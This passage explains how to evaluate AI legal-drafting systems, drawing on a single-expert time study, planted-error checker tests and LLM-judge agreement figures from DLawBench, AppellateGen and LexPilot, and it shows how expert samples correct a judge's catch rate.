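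The study is reasonable evidence that the system can save this expert time, even though review took longer. Six reports by one person cannot show how much time other experts would save. The expert had also helped develop the system, so he knew it unusually well and may have wanted it to succeed. Sigloch and Benzmüller acknowledge that the small number of trials limits what they can generalise, and that they did not assess automation bias. Review may have taken longer because he checked more carefully or because the drafts needed more correction. His reports contained no planted errors, so nobody can tell how many mistakes he missed.

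The researchers planted errors to test the system's software checker. The checker detected 83% of invented dates, numbers and identifiers and 90% of missing ones. For prose statements, it detected 72% of invented ones and 65% of missing ones. It could search the case material for the missing statements, but a missing legal exception may be in a provision that nobody has given the checker.

A single expert's failure can be more informative than a success. If an experienced tenancy lawyer wrongly approves Article 10 for the ten-week letting, the office knows that its review can fail in this way. A correct rejection would show little about what the office's other lawyers would do.

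### Extending the panel with an LLM judge

A language model can do some of the grading, but it cannot replace the lawyers whose ability to verify is being tested. In the four-lawyer study, it could read the 192 written answers and mark whether each identifies the decisive provision. The lawyers would still have to write the reference answers and check a sample of the model's marks.

*DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) used LLM judges to grade 26 models that interviewed simulated clients and then wrote legal memos. Legal experts had listed the questions a lawyer should ask and the points the memo should cover. Three judges, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, marked each item as present or absent, and the score was the median of their three results. Judges did not grade models from their own company, so those models received the average of the other two judges' scores.

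To check the panel of LLM judges, ten legal experts marked 422 items from 40 of the interviews, with three experts assigned to each interview. The panel matched the experts' majority view on 95.5% of the items, while pairs of experts agreed with each other 89.4% of the time. Matching a majority is easier than matching a single expert, because a majority vote removes many individual slips. If the experts' slips were independent and equally common, another expert of the same standard would match the majority about 93.6% of the time, and the panel's lead would shrink from 6.1 percentage points to about 1.9.

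Cohen's kappa between the LLM panel and the experts was 0.848 for both legal points and questions to the client. Among the experts, it was 0.753 for legal points and 0.792 for questions. The kappa values seem to compare the panel with individual experts, which would make them the fairer measure. On this task, the panel therefore agreed with the experts at least as much as they agreed with one another. But the panel only had to match text to a list that experts had written, which is much easier than working out, for example, that Article 12 belongs on the list.

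Broader judgments can produce weaker agreement. In *AppellateGen* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), one LLM judge scored AI-written appeal judgments from 0 to 5, and four legal experts reviewed 50 cases. Kappa was 0.452 for whether the appeal succeeded. Correlations between the judge's scores and the experts' ranged from 0.45 for the facts to 0.77 for the verdict, and the correlation for the application of the law was 0.63. Yang and colleagues call this alignment robust. It is strong enough to suggest which of two systems is better on average, but too weak to establish whether a particular judgment applied the right law.

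More LLM judges add few independent votes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine models from seven families made so many of the same mistakes that they amounted to about two independent votes, and together they did not meaningfully outperform the best single judge. Asking the same model repeatedly helps even less. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings from one model contained only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings.

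Experts should check an LLM judge on cases from the same study and grade those cases before they see the judge's verdicts. In *LexPilot* (2026), a test of legal advice for laypeople, experts reviewed 100 of the judge's decisions for each task and agreed with 92.7% of them on average. A judge can score a high average and still do poorly on wrong answers when those are rare, so the sample should include many answers from both the judge's accepted and rejected groups.

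The expert grades can also correct the judge's total. Suppose the judge grades 1,000 answers to planted errors and marks 800 as catching the error. Experts then grade 50 of those 800 and confirm 45, and grade 50 of the other 200 and find that five did catch the error. The corrected catch rate is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 10%, or 74% instead of 80%. Having the judge grade another 1,000 answers would make this estimate only slightly more precise, because much of the uncertainty comes from the small number of answers the experts graded.
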